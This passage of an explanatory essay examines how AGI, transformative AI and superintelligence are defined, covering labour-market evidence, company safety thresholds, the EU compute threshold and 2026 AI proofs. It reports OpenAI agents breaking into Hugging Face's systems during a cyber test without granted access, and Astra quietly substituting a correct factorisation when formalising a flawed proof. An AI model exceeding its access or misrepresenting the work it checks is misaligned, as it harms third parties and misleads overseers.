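The Remote Labor Index gave a very different result a few weeks later. The Center for AI Safety, whose director led *A Definition of AGI*, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects, which included product animations, architectural plans, video games and data dashboards, had taken more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. Each AI received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.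 The best of the first systems tested, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent.

Models of the same generation had thus come close to matching experts on one sample of paid work and failed almost completely on the other. The type of work explains part of the difference. The Index includes a lot of design, sound and video, while most tasks in *GDPval* end in a document, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Length matters too, because a client can't use an animated advertisement with a missing scene. If a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, independently, it gets the whole project right only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰).

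Developers have released several generations of models since those tests, so neither the 71 nor the 2.5 per cent is a limit on current systems. The gap still matters for anyone drafting a definition, because AI systems in the same autumn could have nearly met or clearly failed the standard "can do economically valuable work", depending on who had collected the work.

### Adoption, jobs and output in 2026

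Surveys of employers show AI use spreading steadily, but do not suggest that AI is about to take over most work. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census question. Large companies are ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

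Surveys of this kind count users, so they are a poor guide to replacement. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has closed its call centre might both answer yes. Replacement should appear in employment figures, where the clearest sign is among young workers. In an August 2026 update whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that, in American payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

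A gap between groups can have causes other than AI. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would hurt young programmers whether or not AI could program. Replacement can also fail to show up in total employment if workers who lose one job find another, or if firms stop recruiting instead of dismissing people. The present evidence supports an early effect on some beginners, which is far short of the "most work" required by a definition that depends on actual replacement.

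Output lags even further behind. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Measured by what users chose to install, AI would therefore seem to have changed little, despite the large increase in coding activity.

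One possible explanation, from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), is that people's capacity to check work limits how much value they can get from machines that produce it. Work is safe to hand over if it is cheap to automate and people can afford to verify it. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into a "Runaway Risk Zone", where unverified output accumulates. The coding figures fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people did not need many more apps.

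National growth figures are an even rougher measure. Building a data centre adds to a country's measured output in the year of construction, even if its computers never replace any workers. A boom in AI investment can therefore raise growth before AI has had any effect on work, and a threshold defined by growth alone would count that increase.

### Why automated work loses its weight

Any definition that refers to a share of valuable work has to be tied to a particular set of prices. Suppose an economy buys work worth 100 units a year and AI takes over a sector worth 60. Competition then cuts that sector's prices by 90 per cent, while other prices and the amount of each kind of work stay the same. The automated sector now costs 6 and everything else still costs 40, for a total of 46. AI does 60 per cent of the work measured at the old prices, but only 13 per cent (6 out of 46) at the new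 ones.

More generally, if AI takes over a share *s* of the original work and its price falls to a fraction *p* of what it was, AI's share of current value is

sp / (sp + 1 − s)

If automated work falls to a tenth of its original price (*p* = 0.1), AI does most of the work by current value only when *s*, its share of the original work, passes 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The threshold of "most economically valuable work" can therefore move further away as AI approaches it, because the jobs AI takes over become cheap and the jobs people still do make up a growing share of total value.

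The example leaves out that people tend to buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If they bought ten times as much of the automated work, spending on it would return to 60 and AI's share to 60 per cent. For AI's share to reach half of current value, they would have to buy 6.7 times as much, since 6.7 × 6 is about 40. That much growth is possible for some services but unlikely for others, such as tax preparation.

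Farming once employed most American workers and now makes up about 1 per cent of the country's output, although people still depend on it for food. Machines that do farm work have taken over a very small part of the economy measured by current value, but a huge part measured by the prices and jobs of 1800.

The obvious remedy is to fix the basket of tasks at a date, as Karnofsky did with 2016 and the 90 per cent threshold does with 2025. Falling prices then make no difference, because each task keeps its old weight. Mann's comparison with inflation applies here because price statisticians face the same choice. An old basket comes to include more things that people no longer buy, but updating it means that the statisticians no longer measure the same thing from year to year. The Charter has no date, so readers who choose different methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same machines.

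A basket of jobs fixed at a given date has the same weaknesses as any task list. The work involved in a job can change while its name stays the same, and some jobs vanish, leaving judges to decide whether a machine could have done work that no one does any more. The result also depends heavily on the date chosen. With a basket from 1800, tractors and combine harvesters would have gone a long way towards the threshold, despite having no intelligence. Such a list needs a further condition to exclude a century of separate inventions, for example that one system or family of systems must do the work, or that the change must happen within a decade.

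A basket of jobs improves on other lists in one respect, because its weights come from what millions of employers paid for and someone defining AGI can't adjust them to favour a particular machine. Readers can question why Marcus and Brundage chose films, novels and Nobel-calibre discoveries for their list.

### Lag, law and prices

The most common objection to economic definitions is that machines may have an ability long before it has any economic effect. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models this delay mathematically. In its model, AI's capability grows continuously and the cost of replacing a worker falls, but large-scale adoption starts to matter only when that cost is low enough compared with wages. Even then, thin profits, the difficulty of reorganising a company and other frictions may delay adoption.

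A simplified version gives a feel for the timing. If replacing a worker costs m₀ at the start, the wage is *w*, and the cost falls at a steady rate *g*, the two are equal after

t = ln(m₀ / w) / g

If a machine costs eight times a worker's wage and its cost halves every year, it becomes competitive after three years. In a country where wages are a quarter as high, it takes two years longer. The same software could therefore cross an economic threshold for AGI in Switzerland years before it did in Vietnam.

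Law and custom can hold back adoption for longer than cost does. Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. He writes that it may one day be possible to automate most of a physician's tasks, but that this may never happen, for ethical reasons or because of social pressure. METR likewise says that the effect on employment depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast the technology advances. A ban on AI doctors, for example, would reduce AI's economic effect without making it less intelligent.

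Employment can also stay high when machines are better at everything. The Foresight Institute draws on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which both sides gain from trade even if one is more productive at every task. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to practice law and leave the typing to him. Similarly, people might keep their jobs alongside superior machines as long as the two differ in what they are relatively good at. Those jobs would not necessarily pay a living wage, and the argument is weaker if companies can cheaply copy the lawyer. Still, it means that full employment would not prove the absence of AGI.

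Nilsson's revision answers all of these objections. If the threshold is whether AI *could* do the work at a stated cost, unions, licences and slow managers no longer affect the result. But employers are also no longer the judges. Somebody has to decide what AI could do from tests on samples of work, such as *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index, which developers can train for and which disagreed by a wide margin in 2025. An economic definition therefore has to either accept the market's delays or give up the market's judgment of what AI can do.

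*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. For the same reason, it found that the economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Mann's trials are a sensible compromise, since real employers would judge real work under conditions that leave out licensing and office politics, but nobody has run them across anything like half the economy.

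### Large effects without generality

AI might also transform the economy without being general. Karnofsky considers it an advantage that his term, "transformative AI", covers this case. He imagines systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, while lacking many ordinary human abilities. A funder preparing for upheaval would still need to plan for such a system.

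For a definition of AGI, however, this is a serious fault, which *A Definition of AGI* illustrated with the iPhone. If generality is also necessary, economic effect alone can't define AGI, and someone has to measure breadth by another method. Weighting by profit or growth requires hardly any breadth, but weighting by jobs requires some, because a machine can't do most paid work without being fairly versatile.

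Conversely, a system with all the abilities of an educated adult might cost too much to employ. The Charter does not mention price, so it leaves open whether such a system would qualify, while Karnofsky's jobs clause excludes it. Transformative AI and AGI are therefore best treated as two different things that may not arrive together.

### Too late for a warning

Economic effects appear only after AGI arrives, which is a further reason to distrust them as a threshold for anyone trying to prepare. A government that waited for unemployment to jump before regulating dangerous systems would be writing the rules after companies had already deployed those systems widely. Employment statistics also take months to collect and longer to interpret, as the argument over young programmers shows.

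How much this matters depends on what the warning is for. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the decision. Policies for workers can respond to observed market effects, such as lost jobs and changes in productivity, because retraining schemes and benefits can still help if they come fairly soon after the damage. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model's ability to help people attack a power grid might not show up in economic data until after an attack.

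AI research is one part of the economy that might give an early warning. A company can use a new model in its own research months before customers see it, and if the model speeds up that research, better models follow sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research, or if it can complete several-week software projects by itself. They call the acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. The laboratories are best placed to measure this acceleration, but they have commercial reasons to keep the figures private.

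## Using several specific thresholds, or none, instead of AGI

An official who protects a power grid needs to know whether a model can break into well-defended computers, but doesn't need to know whether it can write a good novel. Some researchers therefore think people should stop looking for a single AGI threshold. They would set separate thresholds for the abilities that matter to particular decisions, or treat AGI as a term with no practical use.

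### Six objections to AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a "north-star goal", a single aim that guides a whole field. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
- *Bad science.* Vague goals produce claims that nobody can refute. Researchers can explore without a firm hypothesis and then present whatever they find as confirming one.
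- *Presumed neutrality.* Any definition of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having, but researchers often present theirs as purely technical.
- *Goal lottery.* Money, prestige or luck can lead a field to adopt a goal that has little merit.
- *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- *Exclusion.* Developers say AGI will serve everyone, but few of the people it would affect, and few experts from other fields, help to choose the goal.

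They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by different routes, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. If the field still wants one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, but they argue that people already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets the needs of particular users, such as patients.

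Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, though they admit they can't rule it out. They think AGI attracts people because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" raise expectations so high that even a careful definition would encourage hype.

The illusion of consensus is the best supported of the six, since Huang and Brockman could announce AGI without explaining what they meant. The arguments about bad science and the goal lottery are weaker. Image recognition researchers chased benchmark scores for years while hardly mentioning AGI, so dropping the term might not change researchers' habits much.

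### A milestone nobody could act on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that reaching AGI would not be an important event under any definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it changed world politics almost immediately. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and won't have such immediate effects. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

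Narayanan and Kapoor find a serious flaw in each of the usual ways of defining AGI. A definition based on economic effects describes the world as much as the machine, and nobody can test it in a laboratory. If the definition is based on how a system thinks, nobody knows how to check whether a system meets it. If it is based on test results, developers will train for the tests. A more competent version of o3 could become superhuman at chess by downloading a chess program, and might meet some definitions of AGI while still failing at many real tasks. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only after seeing what it had done.

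They also distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning what its surroundings let it do. They think people can keep control by limiting AI's power, however capable it becomes.

An incident in July 2026 makes that harder to accept. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had chosen to give them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had built the test environment badly, and OpenAI did respond by isolating its training systems and restricting their network access. But how strong such barriers need to be depends on what the model can do, so somebody still has to measure its capability.

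The essay accepts this in one case. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, but observe that definitions of AGI don't provide it. A system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the other way round.

### OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attacks

AI companies already set thresholds for individual abilities in their safety frameworks. These documents describe which abilities could make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

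OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it needs them during development as well. A model is Critical for cyber attacks if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
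- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence.

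Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, where it also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

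This question is much easier to answer than whether Astra is AGI, because an attack either takes over the machine or it doesn't. Applying the threshold still required judgement. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have declared the level reached on somewhat less than the wording required. It is better to declare a safety threshold reached too early than too late. OpenAI had also started tightening its controls in August, when it knew only that it couldn't rule the level out.

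### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involved automation.

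The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

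Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, they would improve 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress. If the rate is proportional to √(research effort × computing), doubling research effort alone would raise it by only 41 per cent. Researchers would have to get four times as much done to double the rate.

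It is hard to tell what caused an acceleration. If a company buys twice as many chips while its models take over most of its programming, nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without the models. Anthropic asks only for a plausible link, which makes the threshold easier to trigger but leaves more to Anthropic's own judgement. The company admits that it can't yet give much detail about the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed any of its thresholds.

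OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a bigger acceleration. A model must either be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or bring about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum essay, argues that this threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make as much progress before reaching it as it would in two and a half years at the 2024 pace (the essay says roughly three). The essay also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement, and that no outside body evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outsiders did test its biological and cyber abilities.

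The essay suggests that developers halt when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold is much clearer than "superhuman". But somebody would first have to build a large set of two-month tasks and measure how long people take to do them, which would be slow and expensive.

### Counting computation instead

The EU AI Act avoids most of these measurement problems by basing its threshold on training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

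For a language model, engineers estimate the training computation as about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would be just over it at 1.08 × 10²⁵. Few people would expect the larger model to be much more dangerous, but a developer can work out in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold, and a regulator can check the calculation.

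Sarma and colleagues noted that models trained with equal amounts of computing can differ in ability. This weakness becomes more serious over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations using only an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. A model trained at the same threshold with the newer methods would be more capable than the original.

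The Act partly allows for this. The European Commission can change the figure, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. A company whose model is above the figure can also argue that the model is not a systemic risk. The figure is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, which is a better use of such a crude measure than letting it settle the question.

### Do specific thresholds stay the same?

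A company can revise a specific threshold by changing the standard a model has to meet, or by keeping the standard and changing how the company responds once a model meets it, and both have happened.

The wording on AI research in Anthropic's policy has changed a great deal since version 2.0, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the wording with a single sentence.

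| Version | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the rate of progress compared with the fastest pace seen without much help from AI |

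Anthropic raised the standard considerably in version 3.0 by dropping the condition about entry-level researchers, because a company could automate its junior research jobs well before its overall progress doubled. In the same version, Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards. The dropped condition could have served as one. The condition in version 3.4 about replacing researchers doesn't restore it, because replacing every researcher is far harder than replacing an entry-level one.

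Anthropic made a smaller change in version 3.1. Readers had noticed that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either the growth in AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic defined the term more clearly and said that this clarification did not significantly alter the policy. Version 3.4 uses the first meaning, which is a higher standard than the second.

Changing the baseline may have raised the threshold again. Suppose AI's abilities grew by 10 points a year on some scale from 2018 to 2024, and then by 15 points a year because companies spent more money. Version 3.0 would require 20 points a year, but version 3.4 would require at least 30, so a pace of 25 would have been enough in February but not in July. The change is defensible, because under the old baseline the effects of heavy spending on chips could be mistaken for automation.

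Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In version 3.0, a model had to give significant help to a team trying to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, it has to substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, but the damage only has to be comparable with that of COVID-19. Whether the threshold rose overall depends on which of these two abilities models develop first.

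The largest change in February was to what Anthropic promised to do when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It said the company could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if only careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. This is a fair defence of the weaker promise, but not of the higher standard for AI research, which Anthropic could have left unchanged.

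By contrast, OpenAI has barely changed its definition of the Critical level for cyber attacks, but has been more flexible in its response. The August and September posts about Astra use the 2025 framework's wording, omitting only "tool-augmented". The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls, and in September it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

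OpenAI had already loosened the response in April 2025, when it allowed for releasing a Critical model if a rival had released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully, according to the forum essay on self-improvement.

A company can also describe a threshold differently outside its framework. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High for cyber attacks if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. In a later post, OpenAI said it meant models that could attack well-defended systems through unknown flaws or "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, and assisting is much easier than automating a whole attack.

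Specific thresholds therefore also shift, but the changes are easier to trace. Companies number and date their policies, so outsiders can compare versions line by line, whereas nobody can say what Huang changed between his two announcements of AGI.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

By August 2025, Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term", and Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* connects this with OpenAI's shift towards talking about AI that can do research by itself. That October, he gave September 2026 as the target for an "automated AI research intern". In his post, he mentioned how many chips it would run on but gave no criteria for deciding whether the target had been met.

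OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached this goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

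This is more specific than a claim of AGI because it states the kind of work, its length and the role left to people. But it sets no success rate, and a system that needs help on most of the half-day tasks it completes meets the definition only if "under human direction" includes frequent help. OpenAI also chose the date, the definition and the measurements, so it had a strong incentive to conclude that it had built the intern on time.

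The intern is not one of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, so announcing it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. The nearest threshold is the High level for self-improvement, which a model reaches when it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. A system that completes several days' work under direction sounds fairly close to that. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security once a model reaches the High level, so it is more useful for an outsider to ask about that level than about the intern.

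### Why keep the word?

The best argument for keeping AGI as a concept is that a list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody has thought to include. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework but dropped it from the second. A model might also be dangerous because it combines several fairly good abilities. It could plan a theft, talk its way past the staff and hide the evidence without being exceptional at any of these. Someone watching for broad ability has reason to worry about that model, even if it crosses none of the specific thresholds.

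A familiar term also helps people compare forecasts over many years. Sarma and colleagues report that between two editions of one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Since both moved in the same direction, the change probably wasn't a quirk of one definition. A new threshold for attacking browsers has no past forecasts to compare. However, these comparisons depend on each question keeping its wording, so they are a better argument for keeping definitions fixed than for keeping the word "AGI".

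The term "AGI" also attracts public attention, which can help people hold companies to account. Gizmodo lists several executives who had turned against the term, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said he had "always disliked" it, and Salesforce's Marc Benioff, who called it marketing "hypnosis". Gizmodo suspected that they were backing away from a promise they couldn't keep with language models. That explanation looks weaker since Brockman's announcement in September 2026, but companies can still gain from replacing a widely known goal with one they define and measure themselves.

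Sarma and colleagues keep the term AGI for comparing forecasts but want governments to act on observable triggers. This avoids most of the harm that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, because nobody has to decide whether a machine is AGI before tightening security around it.

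## Defining superintelligence when no human can match the system

Testers can assess whether a system is AGI by giving people and the system the same tasks and comparing the scores. This works less well as the system surpasses people. On a percentile scale, a system that narrowly beats the best person scores 100, and so does one that wins by a wide margin. People also write the questions and mark the answers, and a marker who couldn't have solved a problem may not recognise a good solution. Anyone setting a threshold for superintelligence therefore has to specify how far above human performance it lies and find a way to measure performance beyond any person's.

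### Better than whom?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The highest level in DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* requires a system to outperform every human.

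Later definitions are similar to these. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses even the most advanced humans in every cognitive domain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also compares AI with the best humans but specifies how much better it must be. Meta's annual report has a much vaguer definition, which Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* gives as AI that surpasses human intelligence.

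| Definition | Whom it must beat | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The best individual at each activity | "Far" | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans (which ones is unclear) | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains |
| *Levels of AGI*, top row, 2023 | Every individual | Any margin | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "All humans" | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
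| AI Futures Project, 2025 | The best individuals | Twice the gap between them and the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Meta's annual report, 2026 | Human intelligence | Not stated | Not stated |

No single person is the best at everything, so a machine that meets Good's definition has to outperform the best person at each activity. It might still lose to a good team, because fifty scientists can divide up a problem and catch each other's mistakes. None of these definitions clearly requires a system to outperform such a team. The Statement's "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, which would be a much higher bar. The comparison with a team also depends on how many copies of the machine may take part. Bostrom allowed for this by describing a "collective" superintelligence, made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform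 any existing group.

The AI Futures Project's margin is the only one in the table that a tester could calculate, though it needs a scale on which gaps mean something. Chess has one. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half. Take 2,500 as the rating of a middling grandmaster and 2,840 as that of the world's best player. The gap is 340 points, so a superintelligent player would need another 680, or 3,520, and would score about 98 per cent against the champion. The best chess programs have ratings of around 3,600, although they earn them mostly by playing each other. But there is no such scale for diplomacy or biology, where "twice the gap" is only slightly more definite than "greatly".

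### Marking work that nobody could have done

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the two prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if a computer took a year to find them. An evaluator can check a sorting program by running it and seeing whether the list comes out in order. Such tests let a weaker evaluator assess a stronger solver, though a program may still fail on an input that nobody tried.

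Head-to-head contests don't need a grader. Chess programs surpassed human players decades ago, and people can still rank them by having them play one another. But this method requires a clear winner. If two AI systems debate economic policy in front of human judges, the judges may choose the more persuasive system even if it is wrong.

Predictions supply their own answers, given time and a lot of questions. Suppose the best human forecaster is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 65 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the five-point gap is twice its standard error only when

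2 × √[(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / n] = 0.05

which gives *n*, the number of questions, as about 750. That is practical for next month's share prices. It is hopeless for the effects of a pension reform over 40 years.

Open research problems are useful tests because their answers cannot have leaked into the training data. But each problem works as a test only once, and a company can try dozens and announce only its successes. Mathematics suits this kind of test best, because its problems can stay open for a century and software can check a proof.

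### What the proofs of 2026 establish

Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had proved that a fluid can do this if a smooth outside force acts on it, which Clay's rules allow. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together as agents, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

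Few mathematicians think the result is wrong. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree on its correctness. But in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the code with OpenAI's 166-page written proof and found that the two don't match. For example, one estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code needs five and is therefore weaker.

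Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a "proof" that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

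They claim only that the code doesn't show that OpenAI's written proof is correct, not that the proof contains an error. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). One valid proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether AI solved the problem.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts in early October, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. Later that month OpenAI announced three more results, which outsiders have been able to check to different degrees. The table also includes two November results by people outside OpenAI.

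| Result | What outsiders have checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | The Lean code compiles | Whether the written proof is right; Clay's review |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI, October) | OpenAI released the model's output, which experts were starting to study | The experts' verdict |
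| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem | The 1,147-page written proof is unpublished; the second half of the prize problem is untouched |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November) | The statement and the Lean proof | The written version is unpublished, and nobody has read the whole argument |
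| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI help, November) | Nothing in full, because a file of numerical data is missing | The result itself |

OpenAI chose the five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists don't claim to fully understand the written proof. But they have published the code, so others can repeat the check.

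The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, had the most thorough check. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from a shared library, where experts had already vetted it.
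- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Only the first of these needed human experts, and they could do it without following the proof. The certificate had already confirmed the statement, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported some days later that nobody outside the team had. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran one early set of checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, which would be a worry if there were no other checks.

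The Clay Mathematics Institute will take much longer. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that a solution must be in print for at least two years and win general acceptance before Clay considers it for a prize. Its own comment on the first Navier–Stokes result was that the problem had "apparently been settled".

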